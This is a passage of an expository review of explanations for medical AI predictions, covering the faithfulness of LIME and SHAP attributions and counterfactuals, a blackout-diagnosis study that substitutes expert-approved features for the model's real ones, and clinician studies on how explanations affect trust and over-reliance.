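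Attributions can be more useful when the reader knows something about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a patient's prediction informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. If the model may be a decision tree of any size, SHAP values aren't informative, because some tree fits both the values and any pattern of predictions elsewhere. The same values are informative if the reader knows that the tree has only a few levels. Counterfactuals also become informative once there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. A system could therefore make its arguments more useful by stating what kind of model made the prediction.

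### Replacing the model's reasons

After LIME has calculated the weights, the blackout system's replacement rule swaps top-ranked features that are not on the medical experts' list for ones that are. The rule therefore changes the explanation only when the model relies on something the experts did not expect, which is when a physician most needs to see the real reason. If the model relied on patients' ID numbers, as in the opening section's example, the generated argument would name a symptom from the experts' list instead.

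The replacement may also describe the model poorly. It could come from far down LIME's ranking, with a weight close to zero, or have a negative weight and count against the diagnosis. Liedeker and colleagues give no minimum weight and don't mention checking whether the weight is positive.

The rule also raises plausibility ratings by construction, because the system removed features that experts considered irrelevant before physicians rated how plausible the explanations were. The study's medical co-authors work in the two departments the participants came from, so the physicians may have been rating reasons their own colleagues had chosen. Liedeker and colleagues describe the rule only for the attribution template, which received the highest ratings, so the rule could account for part of that template's advantage over the others.

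The rule is defensible because a list of medically odd features may be useless to a busy physician, even if it is faithful. Ten of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to use actionable data, such as trends in vital signs, instead of routine figures such as length of stay. One senior nurse pointed out that staff already know longer stays carry more risk. Replacing a feature may also lose little if LIME's weights are nearly tied, or if two findings usually occur together and the model relied on the less familiar one.

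These benefits don't require hiding anything. The system could print the accepted finding, add "The finding that most influenced the model was one that neurologists do not consider relevant to syncope," and name that finding. Developers could also count the replacements, since frequent replacements would suggest a problem with the model. Or they could remove the rejected features before training and measure how much accuracy the model loses. The model then couldn't use those features, so the sentences would need no filter.

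### Claims about the patient and claims about the model

The attribution sentence for the Monopoly player concludes that "the patient very likely has syncope" from the posture in which the episodes occur and the relief that lying down can bring. Its premises and conclusion are about the patient, but LIME provides evidence only about the model. It measures how the model's output changes when a program alters the patient's record, so even a perfect attribution can't show that posture is good evidence of syncope.

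The words "very likely" also imply that the diagnosis has a high probability. The published template uses "most likely", which means only that the predicted diagnosis ranks first. If the network gave syncope 40%, epilepsy 35% and a psychogenic seizure 25%, syncope would be the most likely diagnosis but not a very likely one. The network calculates these probabilities, so the sentence could include the figure.

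Relief on lying down needs separate treatment because it isn't among the 36 variables that Liedeker and colleagues describe. Assuming that LIME did give posture a positive weight, the output could read:

> The model ranks syncope first, with a probability of [number]. According to LIME, one finding that raised this probability was that the episodes occur only while standing or walking. The patient's letter also mentions relief on lying down, but the model did not use this detail.

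A separate sentence could then argue for the diagnosis itself, for example by citing the NICE guideline on posture and fainting. A physician could accept that argument and still doubt the model, or find that the model had relied on something else.

The other templates need similar changes. "The most likely diagnosis would be an epileptic seizure" should become "the model would rank an epileptic seizure first". In sentences that exclude a diagnosis, "can be ruled out" should become "the model gives this diagnosis a probability of only [number]". A clinician has to decide whether that probability is low enough to stop looking for epilepsy, given the harm of missing it.

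### What readers infer

Even a carefully worded sentence can mislead a physician about the model. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and showed them the conflicting explanations of the deterioration alerts. The conflicts did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alerts were accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and one senior doctor compared this with ordinary medicine, where different pieces of evidence often support one conclusion.

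This attitude is sensible if an alert only prompts someone to examine the patient. It is riskier if the clinician uses the explanation to decide whether to believe the alert. All the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study couldn't show whether a convincing explanation would make clinicians accept a false alert. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred one method to another because "it fits with my ground truth". Clinicians who choose between explanations this way are judging plausibility and may choose the less faithful one.

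Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose stating which conclusions a reader can safely draw. In one of their examples, a model predicts chronic heart disease, and the age of a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22. A doctor might make three natural but unsupported inferences:

- Similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values.
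- If a 53-year-old's age has a SHAP value of zero, this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- If SHAP values for age are higher among older patients, the predicted risk rises with age.

The last two can fail because changing a patient's age may also change the SHAP values of other features. Suppose increasing the age raises its SHAP value by 0.1 but lowers the value for chest pain during exercise by 0.3. If the other values stay the same, the prediction falls by 0.2, although a chart of the SHAP values for age slopes upwards. In one example from Günther and colleagues, the chart appears to rise with age while the patient's own prediction falls.

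The explanation card for doctors plots the SHAP values of age for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. The program also varies each patient's age while keeping the other features fixed, and draws lines at the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the chart as the approximate effect of age on the model's predictions for such patients. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning that the SHAP values should not be read this way.

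A card for a counterfactual lists the conditions under which it remains true. In the loan example, an applicant would need savings of 100 German marks. According to the card, higher savings would also work, housing doesn't matter, and opening a checking account or changing jobs might alter the decision. A system for diagnosing blackouts could produce a similar card for "with epileptic activity in the EEG and attacks that also start while sitting, the model would rank epilepsy first", provided that both features were inputs to the network. After changing these two findings, the program would reverse each of the other 34 in turn and list any whose reversal moved epilepsy out of first place.

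Günther and colleagues prove that adding regions of stability can make SHAP values and counterfactuals informative in the sense of their earlier paper. For SHAP, this requires the values to vary little enough within the region. The proof is about what the card contains, so researchers would still have to test whether doctors read it correctly.

### Testing a finished sentence

The scores for narratives written by language models compare a text with its attributions, so a text that accurately repeats a wrong attribution gets a perfect score. Reader ratings cannot replace testing the model either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict how clear people found an explanation. Developers can instead test the finished sentence against the model in four ways.

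| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the named features and compare with removing random ones | The named features affected this prediction more than most | Whether a more influential feature is missing from the sentence |
| Make the stated counterfactual changes and run the model | The sentence is true of the model for this patient | Whether such a patient could exist, or whether fewer changes would do |
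| Repeat the explanation with new random seeds | Chance in the method did not determine the reasons | Whether the reasons are correct, since a method can repeat the same error |
| Compare with a model trained on shuffled diagnoses | The sentences depend on what the model learned | Whether they describe it correctly |

The removal test suits a Bayesian network because the program can leave findings blank instead of inventing baseline values. Suppose removing the two findings named in the sentence lowers the probability of syncope from 85% to 60%, while removing a typical pair lowers it by only three points. The sentence passes the test easily. But if removing some other pair lowers the probability to 40%, the sentence still omits the main reasons. The replacement rule could produce this result. With only 36 findings, the program can compare the named pair with every other pair.

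A sentence can also fail the removal test unfairly, because removing two findings changes nothing if a third is enough for the diagnosis. For other types of model, the result also depends on what replaces the removed values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran removal tests on five data sets, one of them about maternal health, and found that an average-patient baseline scored worse than a baseline of zeros. The study of brain bleeding described earlier also masked regions of the scans to see how the model's output changed.

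Developers of medical counterfactuals more often run the altered record through the model. The breast-cancer and ECG methods described earlier did this. Both tested complete altered records, so a sentence that mentions only some of the changes needs its own test. Sentences that rule out a diagnosis can be tested in a similar way. If a sentence rules out epilepsy because two findings are absent, the program can mark them as present and check whether the probability of epilepsy rises.

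Language models can fail this test on their own answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions. For each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct, then answer the new version. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In one valid attempt, doubling a patient's weight doubled the correct dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. In a failed one, the model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

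The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals in only 63.3% of attempts. The 63.3% figure may understate how often a change had the intended effect, because an attempt also failed if the change was too large or implausible, or if the output had the wrong format. GPT-4o mini, one of the six tested models, judged plausibility in 837 of the 900 cases, so it must have judged some of its own attempts. MedGemma judged the rest, and no clinician checked any of these judgements.

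For the repetition test, a developer could run LIME 100 times on the same patient and count how often the same two findings rank highest. If they do in 55 runs, the sentence could also mention the finding that ranks nearly as high. A separate test is to retrain the model. If the new model is equally accurate but relies on different findings, both explanations may be faithful, each to its own model. The physician would then know that the stated reasons are specific to one model and that the same data could lead to the diagnosis in other ways.

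The shuffled-diagnosis test would be especially useful for checking the replacement rule. A developer would randomly reassign the diagnoses among the training patients, train a second model and generate sentences from it. This model would have learned no real connection between findings and diseases. But when it predicted syncope, the rule would still select findings that experts associate with syncope, and the sentence could sound as convincing as one from the original model. Liedeker and colleagues report none of the four tests. In the nearest medical example, a dialogue study by Feustel and colleagues, the general arguments about diabetes were the same for the model trained on reversed labels as for the model trained on correct labels.

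## What do clinicians think of these explanations?

Liedeker and colleagues asked eight physicians to rate the sentences but did not test the sentences against the network. Such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, though they can show which arguments physicians find convincing and what they think is missing.

### The blackout study

The eight physicians worked in two epilepsy departments, in Bielefeld and Bochum. On a scale from 1 to 5, they put their experience with diagnosing epileptic seizures at 4 on average and their experience with AI at 1.71. (Eight whole-number answers cannot average 1.71 but seven can, so one person probably skipped the question.)

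The researchers drew ten of the 32 outpatient letters at random and shortened them into case reports. Four of the patients had epileptic seizures, three had syncope and three had psychogenic seizures. For each case, the physicians first chose a diagnosis, rated how sure they were, and wrote a short explanation of their own. They then read the attribution, counterfactual and exclusion arguments one after another. For each argument they rated four statements from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (fully applies):

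- The explanation is comprehensible.
- It is plausible.
- It is complete and contains the most important features for justifying the diagnosis.
- I would explain the case to a colleague in a similar way.

This came to 120 ratings per physician, and the survey took about an hour and a half.

The cases were fairly easy for these specialists. All eight chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. The other two patients had focal epileptic seizures, which start in one part of the brain. Everyone who gave a diagnosis for them was right, but two participants gave none. Average certainty was 4.13 across all ten cases, but only 2.5 and 2.8 for the two focal seizure cases.

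Liedeker and colleagues present the ratings as box plots and describe them in words:

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual and exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | Best by a clear margin | Medians still above 3 |
| Plausible | Best | Further behind than on comprehensibility |
| Complete | Moderate | Rather low |
| Would use something similar with a colleague | Mostly low | Mostly low |

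The completeness ratings surprised the researchers, who had expected counterfactual and exclusion arguments to seem more complete because these cover the rival diagnoses. They also say that all the arguments contain the same number of features, but this is true only per sentence. A counterfactual or exclusion argument has two sentences and can name four features, twice as many as an attribution argument.

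The result may be due to the wording of the statement, which is about the features that justify the diagnosis. Neither of the longer arguments names a finding in favour of the predicted diagnosis. For example, a physician who thinks the Monopoly player fainted from standing up will not find that reason in a sentence about psychiatric history.

### How the physicians explained the cases themselves

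In their own explanations, the physicians most often called the case typical of the disease. They excluded other diagnoses second most often and listed symptoms third. Many explanations combined two of these patterns. One physician described the attack as typical of seizures from the temporal lobe on the side that handles language, and added that the EEG showed matching activity on the left. Another wrote that the history and the attack were typical and that nothing pointed to a different diagnosis. Liedeker and colleagues rank the patterns but don't say how often each occurred.

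The physicians therefore excluded rival diagnoses themselves, yet gave low ratings to arguments that did the same. The choice of findings in those arguments could explain the low ratings. A physician who writes that nothing points to another diagnosis has considered the whole case, while the template requires two findings per rival, which may be poorly chosen, as with the lack of provoking factors in the Monopoly case. A neurologist could reject that reason and still approve of ruling out epilepsy. To test whether physicians object to the exclusion pattern or to the findings used in it, researchers could have one group of physicians fill in the template by hand and ask another group to rate the handwritten and automatic versions without knowing which was which.

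None of the three templates can express the physicians' favourite reason, that the case is typical. To call a case typical, a physician compares the patient's findings as a whole with those of earlier patients, but an attribution scores one finding at a time. The Bayesian network could come closer because it can calculate how probable the patient's full set of findings is under each diagnosis.

### Why they would not repeat the arguments to a colleague

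After analysing the survey, the researchers interviewed the participants by video for about 45 minutes each. They presented the results and asked why physicians who found the arguments fairly good would not use them with a colleague.

One answer was that the physicians did not feel able to trust the arguments because they knew nothing about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the predictions were. This does not fully account for the ratings. The physicians had already diagnosed the cases themselves, usually with confidence, and the physician explanations that Liedeker and colleagues quote contain no probabilities either. The low completeness ratings suggest a simpler reason, that physicians would not repeat an argument that omits findings they consider important. The participants also gave their reasons after seeing the results, when they may have been looking for a way to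 reconcile the results.

Clinicians nevertheless often want information about reliability. The Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed wanted to see how certain a model was about each prediction. In five of the 11 interviews, they also asked about the model's background without being prompted, including its training data, sample size and validation. A template could meet part of this demand by printing the network's probability for each diagnosis.

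The blackout specialists also objected that every case came with the same types of argument. They expected an explanation to depend on how complex or ambiguous the case was, and some suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. Some wanted graphics or statistics about comparable patients, but others feared that extra information would overload them or put doctors off using the system.

Participants also criticised the study's set-up for not resembling a clinic where a physician would rely on such a system. They thought it might be hard to persuade doctors to use decision support at all, but saw possible uses for the study's format in teaching and quality control.

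### What eight physicians can establish

Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that the group was very small, but regard its answers as representative because the participants were experts. Their expertise may make their medical judgements reliable, but it doesn't show that eight people from two departments are typical of physicians. They may also differ from the likely users. These specialists hardly ever missed the diagnosis, unlike the clinicians who first saw the patients in Wardrope's study. A general practitioner or emergency doctor might want the missing medical rule spelled out, while a neurologist would find that tedious.

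The paper calls the attribution arguments "significantly" better in comprehensibility and plausibility, but reports no statistical test. Each type of argument received up to 80 ratings per statement, but these are not independent, since each physician supplied ten of them. A simple test would count how many physicians gave each of two types of argument the higher average rating. With eight physicians, the result would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all eight favoured the same type. If seven did, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

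Other aspects of the design could have favoured attribution. The attribution argument is a single sentence, and the replacement rule had removed features that experts considered irrelevant. Liedeker and colleagues don't mention varying the order of the arguments, so attribution may always have come first.

The study had no condition in which physicians saw a prediction without an argument, and physicians were not asked to reconsider their diagnosis after reading the arguments. It therefore compares three kinds of argument but can't show whether any of them is better than no argument.

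### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

Other researchers have compared attributions with counterfactuals and if-then rules, usually in different formats. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. All participants saw the same patient with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual scenarios, and a rule with two blood values. The rule came from Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that keep the prediction the same even when other features change.

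| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by | A common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | 1.26 | 12 of 15 | Seven were unsure what the values meant |
| Counterfactual table | 2.20 | 1 of 15 | Six mistook the three scenarios for a series over time |
| Anchors rule | 2.53 | 2 of 15 | Ten found it too simple or self-evident |

Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical view. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. But agreement alone did not make an explanation welcome. The internist dismissed the Anchors rule with "I already knew that." The SHAP chart showed five more values besides confirming what clinicians expected, so they could learn something from it.

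Clinicians in a larger survey had a similar preference. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. A neural network had classified five synthetic patients as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and an Anchors rule in random order, and could change their ranking after each.

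All three explanations increased participants' reported trust in and understanding of the model, and changed which features they considered important. Attributions had the strongest effects on every measure, but they also contained more information. Brown and colleagues' attribution explanations included the five features with the largest attributions plus any that appeared in the other two explanations, an average of 5.6 features compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals. All five patients were high-risk cases that a clinician on the team had checked for realism, so the survey can't show whether an explanation would also raise trust in a false alarm.

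The comparisons have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Haas and colleagues compared a chart with a table and a line of text, so their participants may just have preferred charts. In the blackout study, all three arguments were text, and attribution still came first. The attribution sentence in that study was short and may have come first because it was easy to read, but Brown and colleagues' attributions included more features than their other explanations. Clinicians seem to prefer being told which findings counted, although these studies can't show how strong that preference is.

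The Dutch clinicians also preferred attributions because they could take them in at a glance, but some distrusted that simplicity. One called a simple explanation of a complex decision almost "not believable". Röber and colleagues add that experienced users might dismiss a simple chart because they doubt the real reason could be so simple. A sentence that mentions only two features could raise the same doubt.

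### When counterfactuals do better

Clinicians value counterfactuals more when they involve features a patient could change. In a small pilot, reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026), ten cardiologists and internists reviewed three heart patients. They rated the usefulness of counterfactual statements at 4.2 out of 5 and LIME explanations at 3.1, on a scale starting at 1. One counterfactual was that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce the risk by 15%. The physicians liked having something to tell patients and found LIME too technical or abstract.

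The blackout counterfactuals offer patients no such advice, so the two studies test different uses of a counterfactual. The more popular use is riskier because a statement like the cholesterol one sounds like a promise about treatment. Haas and colleagues' participants noticed this problem, and one cardiologist warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, might prompt someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. The same cardiologist said a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life". The Dutch clinicians also raised the question of causality, and one asked why anyone should look at this counterfactual when countless others were possible.

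Much of LIME's poor result is probably due to how its output was presented. The attribution sentences that the blackout specialists rated best also came from LIME, but those physicians saw only two familiar findings in a sentence, not the method itself. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well LIME calculates attributions.

In the pilot, a SHAP chart of the features that matter most across all patients scored highest, at 4.5. Such a chart can't explain the model's prediction for one patient. Hossain and colleagues also showed SHAP charts for individual patients but report no separate rating for them, so the pilot doesn't directly compare SHAP with counterfactuals as explanations of a single prediction.

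### Differences between clinicians

An average preference can hide large differences between specialties. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) recruited five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency physicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients, along with predictions of whether they needed to be admitted. The explanations were SHAP values, a small decision tree that AraucanaXAI fits around the patient's case, and a Bayesian network.

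The infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their cases. Emergency physicians chose it in 44% of theirs and the decision tree in 36%. Two participants talked through their decisions, and the emergency physician said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Both participants spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and more than 30 seconds on a tree.

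The Bayesian network received the lowest ratings. This is relevant to blackouts, where the prediction model is also a Bayesian network and a developer might consider simply showing physicians its structure. But the comparison wasn't quite fair. The network explained its own predictions, while SHAP and the tree explained another model's, and Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their introductory video didn't prepare participants well enough to read the network.

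Two clinicians, one from each specialty, rated every case independently. For all three methods, they agreed poorly on how understandable and how helpful the explanations were. Their agreement never reached 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When clinicians differ this much, a study with eight or ten participants could favour a different explanation if it recruited different people.

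### Words, sentences and symptoms

Most of these comparisons use charts, so they provide little evidence about written arguments. *CHiRPE* is more informative because 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated both charts and written arguments. The system predicts from interview transcripts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. The researchers presented the SHAP attributions for each word in seven formats, which the experts rated from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

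| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Short narrative about one symptom | 4.08 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms plus a narrative | 4.32 |

Grouping words by symptom produced the largest score increase in the table. A chart of isolated words scored 2.18, and a chart of the same attributions grouped by symptom scored 3.71, without any added text. Clinicians think about symptoms such as guilt or suspiciousness, and either is hard to judge from a single word in an interview. Features in tabular data often have clinical meaning already, so adding text may help less.

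In *CHiRPE*, the four formats with text did not differ significantly from one another, although the abstract emphasises the combination of chart and narrative. A language model wrote the narratives, while the "most influential sentences" came directly from the prediction model's input summaries. Selecting existing sentences therefore worked about as well as writing new ones, and leaves less room for error. An automatic check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source.

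The experts could not have noticed most such errors, because they were rating whether they could follow the explanation. Their ratings may also not show how well the narratives explain the model, since the narratives describe what the person experienced, often with a quotation, and SHAP only determines which symptom they cover. A psychiatrist could find such a description useful without learning how the model used the symptom.

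The questionnaire may also have raised all the scores, because it told the experts that the system was more than 90% accurate, called this "very exciting", and invited them to join the paper as clinical advisers. But this is unlikely to explain a two-point gap between formats.

### Requests for more than one explanation

Clinicians often ask for several explanations together. Nearly half of Brown and colleagues' participants preferred this, as did eight of the 15 clinicians Haas and colleagues interviewed. One cardiologist proposed showing the SHAP chart by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh judged explanations of pregnancy risks in three cases. In 30 of the 42 responses, they chose SHAP combined with fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "rather high". Eleven clinicians chose the combination in each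 of the first two cases, but only eight did in the most complex one, where the other six preferred SHAP alone.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested whether people would rather ask for explanations in conversation or find them on a dashboard. Both offered the same SHAP values and counterfactuals for heart disease predictions. In the conversational version, a language model only identifies which explanation the user wants. A program then calculates that explanation and prints it in a fixed template, so the language model never receives the result and can't misreport it.

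The five participants, who ranged from students to practising clinicians, had no clear favourite between the conversation and the dashboard. They found the conversation easier to get started with, but could see everything at once more easily on the dashboard. All three who gave interviews wanted a single tool with both.

Clinicians may read less than these requests suggest, because it is easy to ask for an extra option in a survey. Seven of Haas and colleagues' participants complained that the counterfactual table was too dense or took too long, and Kornowicz's participants paid little attention to evidence they had to click to see.

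### Liking, understanding and noticing errors

The best result for understanding comes from a study of a commercial tool. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 other care providers. Each saw eight displays for real patients with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result, and all 30 participants preferred the display with SHAP values.

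This seems to conflict with the QCancer study, where most medical students could not identify the correct meaning of a percentage, but the difference may be due to the tasks. Someone can see from a chart that a laboratory value raised the risk score without knowing what the number measures or what would happen if the value changed. The 98% therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that clinicians avoid the mistaken inferences described in the section on faithfulness.

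There are also reasons to be cautious about the unanimous answers. Several of the researchers, including Watson, also contributed to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues), which describes how such a tool was developed and validated. An independent group might have asked harder questions. When everyone says that an explanation helped every time, we also can't tell from the answers when it helps most.

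Clinicians who rate explanations favourably may still miss wrong predictions. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and told participants that some were. The clinicians still agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they accepted all 50 correct ones, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some of those decisions could reasonably have gone either way. The explanations may not have caused the high agreement, because participants gave their verdicts only after seeing all three and nobody judged the cases without any. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* similarly found that clinicians generally rated explanations favourably, but that the most rigorous studies were less encouraging about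 performance.

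## Do the explanations improve clinical decisions?

Because clinicians can like an explanation and still accept a wrong prediction, researchers have to record what clinicians decide. Four outcomes need separate measurements:

- Do clinicians follow the advice?
- Are their final decisions right?
- Do they reject advice that is wrong?
- Are they more confident when they are right than when they are wrong?

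An explanation can make clinicians' decisions more accurate overall while increasing over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. This happens, for example, when the system is nearly always right and the explanation persuades clinicians to accept everything the system recommends.

### Following advice on blood transfusions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports the closest test of adding words to feature attributions. In the experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products read short case descriptions and made decisions about ordering blood for surgery, both before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation, with six cases for each format.

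The experiment measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice, using a quantity called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final decision}-\text{initial decision}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial decision}}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and the surgeon changes the order to 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the surgeon kept the original order, 1 means the surgeon adopted the advice, and a negative value means the surgeon changed the order in the opposite direction from the advice. The formula is undefined when the initial decision already matches the advice, so it leaves out cases in which the clinician and the system make the same mistake.

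| Average weight of advice | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior physicians) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The differences were statistically significant for faculty, residents and emergency departments, but not for fellows or surgical departments. For faculty, SHAP values accounted for more than half of the increase, and the clinical explanation accounted for the rest. Residents responded more to the clinical explanation. Nobody saw the clinical explanation without SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether it would have worked as well alone.

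Greater acceptance helps only if the advice is better than the clinician's own plan. If the surgeon's original 2 units were right, the surgeon would order about 3.4 units with a weight of 0.34 and about 4.9 with a weight of 0.73, so the more persuasive format would roughly double the error. If 6 units were right, the same shift would cut the error from 2.6 units to 1.1.

The other outcomes, trust, satisfaction and usability, don't depend on whether the advice is right either. Average usability scores, out of 100, rose from 60 to 69 with SHAP and 73 with the clinical explanation. Clinicians who gave higher ratings also tended to accept more of the advice. The experiment is good evidence that a clinical explanation persuades clinicians, but not that it improves their orders.

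### Step-by-step reasons and lists of alternatives

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured whether physicians were right. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, from a short description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats:

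- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning
- the five likeliest diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each position.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only an answer and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw the list. Neither of those groups was significantly more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone.

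Part of this advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare answer. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was right in 65%. One extra correct answer in 20 cases could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this check also removes the cases in which the format could matter most.

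The effect of each format is clearer in how the radiologists responded to right and wrong diagnoses. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer, so the reasoning mainly helped them accept correct ones. The comparison is also rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a bare answer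 and seven with the list.

The list's poor result is relevant to the blackout system's exclusion arguments because GPT-4 also gave reasons against the less likely diagnoses. For a woman with a tumour in one eye that had spread through her body, it ranked metastatic carcinoma first and gave reasons against four alternatives. Its reason against lymphoma of the eye socket, for example, was that such a tumour would not usually spread so widely. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye, which wasn't on the list, so the conclusion was wrong even if every exclusion was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes physicians feel that it covers every possibility.

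Asking the radiologists which format helped would not have revealed any of this. They rated all three as similarly helpful.

### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person got a correct prediction for ten photographs and a wrong one for two. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the prediction.

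| Shown with the prediction | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats rank in the same order in both columns. Formats that made people more likely to accept a correct prediction also made them more likely to accept a wrong one, and written explanations had the largest effect on both. If the explanations had helped people tell good advice from bad, the formats with larger gains from correct predictions would have had smaller losses from wrong ones.

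In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of many different skin conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The model's predictions raised this accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average, and wrong predictions barely changed it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors because they could check the advice against their own knowledge.

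This is less certain because the starting accuracy was only 11.5%, so it couldn't have fallen by 21 points. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong answer would show over-reliance more clearly.

For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied more on the model than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were classed as "deferential". But this label applied to anyone who was wrong on every case the model got wrong, and there were only about two or three such cases. Someone who ignored the model but made different mistakes on those cases would also count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects skill, which helps explain why deferential participants had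 been less accurate before they saw any advice.

Physicians gained 17.7 points with the language model's explanations, the smallest gain among the four formats, and 25.8 with only the prediction and its confidence. This 8-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear ranking of formats for physicians, although *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

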